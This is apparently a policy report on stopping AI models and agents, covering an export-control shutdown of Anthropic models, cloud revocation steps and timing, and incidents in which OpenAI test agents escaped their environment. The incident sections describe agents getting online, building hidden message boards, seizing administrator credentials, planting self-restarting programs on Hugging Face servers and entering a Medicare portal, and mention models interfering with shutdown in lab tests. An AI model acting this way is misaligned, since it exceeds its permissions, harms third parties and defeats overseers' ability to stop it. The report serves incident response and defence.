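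The shutdown harmed people who had no part in the dispute. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in his country had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). The European Commission objected to measures that discriminate against partners. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which reduced the disruption for customers who could switch to them.

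Accounts differ on whether the danger justified this. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models found the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. In the example's terms, the government put H very high and Anthropic put it low. But once the letter arrived, Anthropic also had to count the penalties for every foreign user it missed, so a blanket shutdown became the safe choice for the company whatever it thought of the bypass.

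Two weeks later, the government replaced the blanket shutdown with an allowlist. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a new letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, all American. The exemption covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic no longer had to establish anyone's nationality, only which organisation an account belonged to, which it could do. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed off, and a list of organisations would have been little use for a product that anyone could sign up for.

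On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model. The classifier checks only the request, so it doesn't need records of who is asking. It also blocks more of legitimate users' harmless coding work than before.

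When a fault lies in one kind of request, as it did here, a filter like this should come before any attempt to sort the users. But this filter took more than two weeks to build, test and get approved, so Anthropic would still have needed another measure for the first night.

Anthropic can no longer see some of these records. For the successor model, Fable 5.1, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and reviews them itself, without sharing them with Anthropic. Amazon's customers had objected to the earlier arrangement. The change protects their confidentiality, but it also makes Anthropic depend on Amazon again to find a dangerous account on Bedrock.

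### The export-control letter and the doubts about it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first, so the requirement can take effect the same day. He cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

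The main doubt is whether using a model remotely is an export. Mayer Brown points out that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. US rules do treat releasing technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. But a person who uses Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

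The government could reply that access is a release because of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak, since the regulations say that potential access to technology is not a release. The regulations also exempt a program's machine-readable code from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison between distillation and this kind of reconstruction seems sound, although no court has ruled on it.

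Rozenshtein suggests another route. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count. That would support controlling particular outputs, but the letter named the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers might help produce. The military-intelligence power also concerns a short list of countries, so it cannot easily justify the letter's geographical reach, which includes a licence requirement for Canadians.

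Export law applies most clearly to the model's weights, since they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and left every customer connected. The shutdown depended on extending export law to customers' access, the reading that lawyers doubt most. Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. Later analysts, who had its text, have been more sceptical.

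The courts never settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented the company. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* quotes the letter of 30 June, in which the department reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Until a court rules or Congress passes one of the bills that would replace export law for this purpose, a developer that receives such a letter will probably do what Anthropic did, even though the law may be doubtful, because the penalties are large and a lawsuit would take too long.

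### Microsoft's blocklist and Starlink's allowlist

Microsoft faced a similar problem in 2025, when it knew who a customer was but would not read the customer's data. In August the Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' telephone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

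Smith said that Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's content but had checked the newspaper's claims against its own business records, including financial statements and internal messages. These supported parts of the report, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft knew where to look from the newspaper's reporting, and could confirm from its business records that the customer was using the services, but not what was in the recordings. The only public evidence that nobody opened the files is Microsoft's own statement.

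A blocklist worked because there was one customer, with a name and a contract, that couldn't easily return as somebody else. But it was slow, and Smith's announcement came seven weeks after the newspaper report. Withdrawing Microsoft's services did not stop the surveillance, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the first article.

SpaceX had the opposite problem in Ukraine, where it had thousands of customers and could not reliably tell which army some of them belonged to. Ukrainian forces depend on its Starlink terminals, which connect to the internet by satellite, but Russian forces had acquired terminals through intermediaries and were using them at the front and on drones. SpaceX could switch off any terminal and could see roughly where it was. Near the front line, however, the two armies were a few kilometres apart, so a rough location did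 not show which side was using a terminal. The name on the account did not show this either, since it might belong to a volunteer who had donated the terminal or to a smuggler.

In early February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced an allowlist. Owners registered their terminals with the Ukrainian authorities, with separate procedures for civilians, companies and the armed forces, and the government sent SpaceX a list of the approved terminals. Unregistered terminals in Ukraine stopped working. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, said within days that registered terminals were working and that Russian ones had lost their connection. SpaceX could disconnect terminals, but the allowlist depended on registration data that Ukraine's ministries and army units had to supply.

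Ukraine's terminal allowlist led to both kinds of mistake described in the 10,000-account example. Some Ukrainian units reportedly lost their connection because nobody had registered their terminals yet. Ukrainian officials also warned that Russia was pressing Ukrainians, including relatives of prisoners of war, to register terminals on its behalf. Ukraine accepted the disruption because each Russian terminal could get people killed, and because its own soldiers could get back online by registering. Anthropic's users had no way to regain access by registering on 12 June. Nobody had a register of who counted as a foreign person, and the order left no time to make one.

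## Stopping a model that runs on cloud servers

After deciding whom to cut off, the developer and its hosts have to carry out the shutdown, often on computers in several countries. A popular model runs as many copies. Each host keeps copies in every region (a group of data centres in one part of the world), customers may have versions adapted to their own data, and some requests wait in queues for hours.

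### The steps in order

A full shutdown has seven steps, and they usually need several parties.

| Step | Who performs it | What they need from the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | Host, developer and deployer, each for its own records | The period, accounts and request numbers to keep |
| 2. Freeze new access | Host; developer, on its own service | The name of every version to freeze |
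| 3. Revoke credentials | Host, for its customers; software firm, for its agents | The accounts to block, unless everyone loses access |
| 4. Stop inference | Each host, in every region | A request from the developer that the host can verify |
| 5. Cancel queued and batch jobs | Host, or the customer that submitted the job | The job's identifier |
| 6. Move dependent services to a fallback | Deployer and software firm | Early warning, and advice on which other models are safe |
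| 7. Block restart | Host, developer and software firm | Agreement on who may approve the model's return |

The parties should preserve evidence first because later steps can destroy it. Stopping a server erases whatever was only in its memory. Each party should suspend its routine deletion of logs and copy the evidence it has. If people are in danger, the shutdown should go ahead while someone else copies the evidence. A host should also secure its records before it alerts a suspected customer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it sometimes helps to keep an attacker unaware while investigators work out the attacker's identity and goals.

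Freezing new access keeps the problem from growing during the remaining steps. Bedrock customers once had to activate each model themselves, but models are now enabled by default, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), so a freeze there requires a deliberate block. Anthropic's models still require a one-time form, so refusing new forms would keep out organisations that had never used them.

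AWS already stops new customers from adopting a model that it is retiring once the notice period begins, according to its *Model lifecycle*. But customers who have already adapted the model to their own data can still create new deployments of their version, so an emergency freeze has to cover those versions too. A large deployer can also impose its own freeze across all its accounts. AWS recommends doing this with a list of allowed models, because it considers it impractical to update a list of blocked models whenever a new one appears.

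Revoking credentials is the main step in a targeted shutdown. It is also useful in a blanket shutdown, because a dangerous customer could otherwise move to another model at the same host. If the software firm opened a separate, named session for each hospital, it could block a single hospital by the method in AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. The firm has to prepare for this, because the procedure in AWS's *Revoke user access* relies on an administrator having already written the policy that denies all access. AWS also recommends automating the steps.

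To stop inference, the developer has to contact every host, as Anthropic did in June when it asked AWS to revoke two Claude models in all regions. A host that offers the model by two routes, as AWS did with Fable 5, has to close both. The host also has to check that the request is genuine, because a forged one could easily cut off thousands of businesses. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers, regulators and hosts write a shared playbook in advance, setting out what each can see and restrict, and when each must inform the others.

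The ordinary process for retiring a model also removes it from every region, but AWS gives six months' notice for most models on Bedrock and 45 days for some. AWS lets a customer and a developer arrange privately for access to continue after the removal date. In an emergency, the developer should check whether it has agreed to any such arrangement.

A batch job is a large set of requests that a customer submits at once and collects later. Revoking the customer's credential may not stop a job that the host has already accepted, so someone has to cancel it separately. AWS explains that Bedrock customers cancel jobs one at a time. But the policy AWS suggests for shutting out a compromised user denies every action, which would include cancelling jobs. The software firm should therefore keep a separate emergency account that can still cancel them.

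The move to a fallback is the sixth step, but developers should warn customers much earlier. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to contact safety-critical customers first. To do that at night, a developer needs a customer list already sorted by how much harm an interruption would cause.

An AI system can start running again after a successful shutdown. On AWS, a person or program can temporarily take on a role, which is a set of permissions. If an administrator revokes the role's current sessions, the block doesn't apply to a user who takes on the role again afterwards, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. An agent's program might do this automatically within seconds. The firm therefore also has to change the role's permissions, and the host has to stop its own systems from reloading the model. Even then, the agents may continue elsewhere with another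 model.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest banning redeployment until an independent reviewer approves it. They also advise developers to include emergency exceptions in any contract that promises a minimum level of service, so that they aren't under pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

### Why access continues after revocation

Many services give a user a temporary pass, called a token, and accept it until it expires without checking with the issuer again. Microsoft's tokens normally last an hour. Microsoft acknowledges that deleting a user's account may therefore take up to an hour to have any effect on Azure DevOps, a service for software teams.

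Microsoft tried shorter tokens but found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. It instead built a channel through which the issuer can tell a service to reject a token before it expires. The rejection usually takes effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Tokens in sessions that use this channel can last 28 hours, so if the channel fails, a user could stay connected for longer than before. Microsoft first offered the feature for email, Teams and SharePoint, so a deployer should ask whether it covers their AI service.

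AWS's temporary credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, but an administrator can block their use sooner by removing their permissions, which AWS checks at every request. The credentials remain valid, but requests that use them typically start failing after a few minutes. If a file store or other resource has its own rule that lets the user in, the administrator also has to add an explicit denial to that resource.

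The delay of a few minutes occurs because a large cloud keeps copies of its permission rules in many places, and a change has to reach them all. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* lists the time for a policy change as typically two minutes, but potentially seven minutes or longer. Changes to a group's membership may take hours, and removing somebody is generally slower than adding them. In an emergency, an administrator on Google's cloud should therefore write a rule that denies access, not just remove the user from a group. At Microsoft, changes to groups and access policies can take up to a day, and the company tells administrators who can't wait to revoke the user's session directly.

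Long batch jobs cause another delay. According to OpenAI's *Cancel batch*, a batch can stay in "cancelling" for up to ten minutes, and any results finished by then remain available to the customer. Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch* states that the system may complete requests it can't interrupt, so a cancellation might not stop any requests. On Bedrock, a customer can set a batch job's time limit from 24 to 168 hours. AWS's *ModelInvocationJobSummary* lists "Stopping" and "Stopped" as separate states, so the person running the shutdown should wait for "Stopped" before recording the job as over.

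The slowest part of a shutdown may be reaching the right person. Each host has its own support desk, way of verifying callers and rules on who may remove a model. A developer that phones an ordinary support line outside working hours may spend longer explaining the request than the host needs to carry it out.

### A timing example

In a hypothetical example, a model runs at two hosts, and the developer takes 50 minutes to detect the harm and decide to stop the model. Host A needs 10 minutes' notice, after which its last token remains valid for 60 minutes. Host B needs 120 minutes' notice, after which its longest job runs for another 240 minutes.

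Let D be the time for detection and decision, N the notice that a host needs, and R the time for which its last token or job then continues. The hosts work in parallel, so the full shutdown takes D plus the largest value of N + R at any host:

50 + max(10 + 60, 120 + 240) = 50 + max(70, 360) = 410 minutes

Host A finishes after 120 minutes, but the model runs at Host B for almost five hours more. The run-on time, counted from the decision, is 360 minutes.

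| Change | Host A stops after | Host B stops after | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 410 minutes | 410 minutes |
| Host A rejects old tokens at once | 60 | 410 | 410 |
| Detection and decision take 20 minutes | 90 | 380 | 380 |
| Host B needs only 10 minutes' notice | 120 | 300 | 300 |
| Host B can end running jobs at once | 120 | 170 | 170 |
| Host B makes both changes | 120 | 60 | 120 |

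Ending Host B's jobs at once saves the most time, 240 minutes. Improving Host A alone saves no time, although its tokens become the bottleneck once Host B has made both changes. The developer could also warn Host B 30 minutes before deciding on a shutdown, which would cut the full shutdown to 380 minutes but risk some false alarms.

The total time can exaggerate the danger, because after 170 minutes Host B accepts no new work and only finishes what it has started. Letting the last job finish is fine if it is translating hospital leaflets, but if it is searching for flaws in a power company's software, the developer should insist on a contract that lets the host end jobs midway.

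A faster decision saves only 30 minutes here, but it can matter most when harm builds up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. In one of their invented AI scenarios, a rise in bad answers above 3% automatically cuts off all but a few essential users. A few hours later, while the chief executive is asleep, the head of the security team orders a complete shutdown, as the playbook allows.

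### Measures short of a full shutdown

By restricting the model, a developer can often limit the harm while it waits for the slowest host, or avoid a full shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues adapted this approach from cybersecurity in 2023, sorting the measures into limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities and permitted uses, with shutdown as the last resort. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes up the approach and adds that developers need continuous monitoring and thresholds for acting.

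Slowing the service is enough when the harm depends on volume. A cap on requests per hour can cripple a propaganda campaign that needs thousands of posts, and it might slow a faulty scheduling agent enough for clerks to check every change. A cap won't help when a single answer can cause the harm, such as instructions for making a pathogen. A developer can exempt emergency services from the cap. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order a slowdown as well as a shutdown, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

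Disabling a function is enough when the harm depends on it. If customers are retraining a model to remove its safeguards, the developer can turn off retraining and withdraw the retrained versions. If an agent becomes dangerous only during long tasks, the developer can shorten its context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once, but this would also break legitimate applications that send longer documents.

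Suspending accounts suits the same cases as a blocklist, but it fails if attackers can take over other people's accounts. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, users get around a model's filters faster than the company can fix them. The company considers keeping the model available to trusted customers, but concludes that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

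Returning to an earlier version is appropriate when the fault is new. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for example, O'Brien and colleagues would let safety-critical customers keep the current model and move everyone else to the previous one. But the developer must first check that the previous version doesn't have the same fault. If the developer can't tell what is wrong, or can't contain the harm with any of these measures, it should shut the model down completely.

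### Keeping dependent services running

A hospital that loses its scheduling model may miss urgent scans, and a utility that uses a model to sort alarms may suddenly need engineers to read all of them. Small firms may have the fewest alternatives. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that they are likely to depend on the same frontier models, while large companies can afford a wider range. His company sells security products, which gives him a commercial interest, but his point is plausible because a two-person company is unlikely to maintain a second version of its product in case of a shutdown.

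Switching to another developer's model is probably the quickest fallback, but a firm has to prepare by setting up an account with enough capacity, testing its prompts on the new model, and getting permission to send patients' data there. The new model should also run on a different host if the shutdown might close the firm's account with its current one. Many other customers will be switching at the same time, so the new provider may run short of capacity.

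An older version of the same model needs less adjustment, but it may be unavailable when the hospital needs it. During the notice period before AWS removes a model, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it, so a hospital that only keeps the model in reserve could lose it. The hospital also can't count on a long notice period. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

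If the fault is in the scheduler's own program, clerks are a safer fallback than another model, which would receive the same faulty instructions. The clerks need a current list of bookings that they can open without the agent. If the agent handles 40 changes an hour and a clerk can handle 10, two clerks would fall 160 changes behind in an eight-hour shift, so the hospital would need four clerks or a rule about which appointments can wait. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks in June, which is too long to cover with overtime.

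O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require fallbacks for safety-critical services, though they acknowledge that customers may neglect them anyway. They also warn that for some decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, relying on a fallback can be riskier than limiting the model's role from the start. By the same reasoning, a utility shouldn't put a model in charge of the grid if its engineers can't keep the power on without the model.

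## Stopping AI agents that act on other people's computers

Turning off a model at every host stops its agents from producing new instructions, but it doesn't cancel what they have already set up, some of which may be on computers whose owners have no contract with the developer. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an early OpenAI paper on how to divide responsibility for agents, Shavit and colleagues wanted users always to be able to stop an agent, and recommended planning for tasks that the stop leaves half done. For example, if a user stops an agent after it has sent two of five invitations to a meeting, the two guests still expect a meeting, so somebody has to have prepared a message telling them that it is off.

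In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues argued that people who deal with agents need shared systems for tracing an action to whoever is responsible, reporting incidents and reversing what an agent has done. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies did not discover that they were investigating the same agents until a week after the attack ended.

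### What keeps running

The most ordinary thing an agent leaves behind after a shutdown is a scheduled job. If the hospital's agent has set the appointment system to send reminders at seven every morning, they will still go out after the model is stopped. An agent that can open cloud accounts may also have rented a server, which will keep running its programs and costing money until somebody closes the account.

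A credential that an agent created or copied works for anyone who finds it. On 19 July, agents using one OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The later agents used it to regain administrator access to one of the company's internal services. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this.

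Messages to other agents last just as long. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that about 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, used an unauthorised message board that July. OpenAI had shut down an earlier board on 5 July, but agents had built a new one by 8 July. The agents that started the new board used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was active, and deleting the old messages could not undo that training.

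The hardest thing for a developer to remove is software that its agents have left on somebody else's machine. The agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Such a program keeps checking after the model stops and will carry out any instructions still waiting for it. OpenAI could not simply log in to those servers and delete the program.

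### What each party has to stop

At the model, the developer or host stops inference, as in any other shutdown, but the agent's program may still switch to another model.

In the agent software, the operator should first turn off whatever starts new agents, then stop the running ones and cancel their scheduled jobs. Otherwise, the software may replace each agent as it stops. Models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in some laboratory tests, so the stop command should go to a program that the agent can't change. The operator should also keep a list of every account, job and credential the agent created, in a place where the agent can't edit it.

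The tool provider runs a service the agent acts through, such as email, payments or storage. It can cancel the agent's access and hold any queued actions. In July the agents used exposed credentials to store files in a customer's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also relayed traffic through a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. Closing the account and the application would have disrupted the attack without any action on OpenAI's model. OpenAI arranged to preserve the files at Organization 1 before removing them, and those files later led it to Hugging Face.

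The owner of the affected system can disconnect it, cancel credentials and delete foreign software without asking anyone's permission. This is usually the fastest way to protect that system, though it leaves the agent free to try another one. The owner must also identify which credentials the agent took. At Hugging Face, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agent had scrambled its traffic. Investigators found the rest after unscrambling it, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). An owner who can't quickly identify the stolen credentials should replace every credential the agent could have reached.

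### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. The clearest came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff knew which test was responsible and could have stopped it, but they advised that it could continue.

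On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the same service. It took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The leaders of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production servers came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Several of the company's security systems raised alerts, but according to noze, the systems rated the alerts too low and did not connect them during the attack. Hugging Face's staff then stopped the intrusion by cutting the agents' network access, without knowing whose agents they were. The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, about 58 hours after the first leak.

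| Date | Who knew what | Who held the evidence | Who could stop what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI had linked an alert to its test | OpenAI | OpenAI could have stopped the test, but continued it |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI | OpenAI took the service offline, then resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face had alerts but no culprit; OpenAI did not know of the attack | Hugging Face (its servers' logs); OpenAI (the agents' transcripts and messages); outside services (files and traffic) | Hugging Face locked the agents out; OpenAI could have stopped them all; the outside services could have closed the accounts they used |
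| 16–18 July | Everyone could read about the attack, but OpenAI had not connected it to its test | As before, plus agent logs that Hugging Face had recovered | OpenAI could still have stopped the agents |
| 19 July | OpenAI knew that agents were attacking its own systems | OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the test |
| 20 July | Both companies knew that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Both, now comparing their evidence | OpenAI blocked the test completely; Hugging Face had already replaced credentials |

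Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had cancelled the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised servers and informed the police. The company did not know which model had powered the agents. Some of its best evidence was agent logs from an outside server used to launch the attack, which the company said it recovered while stopping the intrusion (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

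Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the logs. It first gave them to commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. A company that expects to investigate an agent should test beforehand whether the model it plans to use will accept such logs.

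OpenAI's agents were still running on 17 July when it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI received an alert about its internal systems, but nobody yet connected the alert with Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later.

The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the files from Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because they were part of the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its evidence. The published accounts don't establish when anyone at Hugging Face recognised that name. If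 someone had recognised it by 16 July, a phone call to OpenAI could have revealed the link four days earlier.

OpenAI could have stopped all the agents on any of these days, but on most of those days it did not know it needed to. Hugging Face knew there was an attack but could only block access to its own systems. During the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the model had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages.

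Stopping the research model took longer. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using that family of models was off, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down a saved version it had missed. That version received little traffic, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

Most of this account of the response comes from OpenAI. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so they checked what the agents did during the attack, but not the decision of 27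 June or the shutdown that began on 19 July.

OpenAI has since changed its rule, and now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. Under this rule, anyone who wanted the test to continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false. The company is also building tools to stop tests by type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

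### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics while researching medical spending, and nobody noticed at the time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives the date as 18 June, which was early morning on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that the agent had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names.

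OpenAI found the incident when it searched billions of past test and training runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using documents the government released in November. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

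| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From first access until the affected organisation knew | About 2 days | 12 weeks |
| From first access until OpenAI connected it to its agents | 9 days | Up to 8 weeks |
| From OpenAI's finding until it sent notice | Same day | At least 4 weeks |
| From the notice until somebody read it | Same day | About 36 hours |

Hugging Face learned of its intrusion quickly because its own staff detected it, while the Medicare portal's operators had to wait for OpenAI to tell them. The four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email are the hardest to justify, since OpenAI already had the information it needed to identify the portal. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking the finding, but it could have sent a short warning first.

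By September there was no agent left to stop, but the delay still mattered because others could probably have used the same weakness during those twelve weeks. According to the email, the model had also been able to create a small file on the server, and only the agency could check whether the file was still there.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said such reports must be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Charlton's criticism is fair, but the government's handling added more than a week, and an earlier email to the same inbox would still have waited for the daily check.

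### Stop controls in commercial agents

OpenAI at least controlled the software that ran its agents, but a hospital that buys an agent depends on whatever controls the vendor has built. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and named four that could act on their own but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a tool for automating office work.

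On some business platforms, a customer can stop one agent only by stopping all of its agents at once or withdrawing the whole deployment. A hospital that needed to stop a faulty scheduling agent would also lose the agents that order supplies and answer the telephone.

The Index relies on public information and correspondence with developers, so it could not check whether the documented controls work. A stop button might close the conversation on the screen but leave a scheduled job running. A product without a documented control might also have one that the vendor explains only to customers. A buyer can find out whether a product's stop control works by asking the vendor to start a harmless scheduled task, stop the agent and show whether the task still runs.

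### Agent identifiers and short-lived credentials

Shavit and colleagues suggested linking an agent's identifier to the person it works for, which could also be done with the identifiers proposed for the hospital's scheduler. Chan and colleagues would let outsiders verify that link. Such identifiers would help most when an ordinary agent goes wrong, like the one that entered the Medicare portal during routine research. If its requests had carried a label and a contact address, anyone who examined the portal's logs would have known whom to contact.

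An identifier is less useful against an agent that uses somebody else's account. At Hugging Face, the agents used real users' credentials, which pointed investigators towards those users. The developer's network could label all outgoing traffic so that the agent could not leave the label off. But the label might disappear if the traffic passed through another company's server, as the agents' traffic did in July. Developers should therefore also keep a record of every outside address their agents contact, to search when a victim calls.

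Credentials that expire quickly reduce the harm even if nobody has identified the agent, because its access ends without anyone cancelling it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends them after the July attack, along with narrow permissions and monitoring of the accounts that programs use. Quick expiry would probably have helped, because the 14 Hugging Face user credentials that an agent found in a public dataset on 10 July all still worked.

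Expiring credentials don't help once an agent has the key that a service uses to sign them, because the agent can then issue itself new ones. This happened at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. The service's owner has to replace the signing key, which also invalidates legitimate users' credentials, so the owner should practise replacing it before an emergency. The owner should also store the key where a program that the agent has taken over cannot read it.

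### A contact point for outsiders

To avoid delays like those in July and September, victims need a contact point for reaching the developer, and developers need one for reaching the people responsible for the affected system. Services Australia had a public address, but nobody monitored it at night. Hugging Face's disclosure also gave an address for reports, but it was useful only to a developer that suspected its own agents.

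A developer's contact point should have staff at all hours who can stop an agent or wake somebody who can. A victim should be able to send the time of the attack, the accounts used and any unfamiliar server names, and learn within an hour or so whether these details match the developer's records. This check doesn't require the victim to reveal its customers' data or the developer to send transcripts.

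Hugging Face did not know which developer to call. A shared desk could have sent Hugging Face's clues to all the large developers at once, and OpenAI could have searched for the name of its own server. This seems the most valuable remedy for an attack like the one in July, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents and lacked only the information. A shared desk won't work against an operator who ignores messages or runs an open-weight model in secret.

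Outsiders could also abuse the desk, for example by reporting a competitor's agents just to get them shut down. A sensible compromise is to pause an agent briefly on a credible report and require logs that match the report before extending the pause. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its internal alerts could also apply to these reports. If an agent controls something essential, such as a hospital's beds, the operator should get a warning before the pause.

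### Limits on agents starting other agents

Many agents can start others to divide up a task, which makes it harder to find everything that has to stop. The operator should set a limit, such as 20 agents, for the whole family, meaning the original agent and all its descendants. Limiting only how many agents each one may start is not enough. If every agent may start three others, one agent can lead to 364 after five generations, counting the original (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243). The operator should also give every new agent an expiry time no later than that of the agent that started it, and be able to stop the whole family with one command.

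These limits would have helped less in July, because OpenAI's own tests had started most of the agents and the agents found each other through a shared service. Separating the tests more strictly would have been a better remedy. A developer also can't enforce a limit on another company's computers. According to noze, the agents at Hugging Face had set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines, so Hugging Face had to remove all the programs before any could restore the others.

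## Stopping copies and devices outside the developer's reach

Hugging Face's staff could delete the agents' programs because those programs were on the company's servers. A developer has no such access to a laptop in another country that holds a copy of its model. It can only ask the owner to stop, unless the maker of the laptop or its chip built in a way to stop it remotely.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

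A downloaded copy of an open-weight model can run without an internet connection and doesn't contact the developer when it runs, so the developer can't shut it down remotely.

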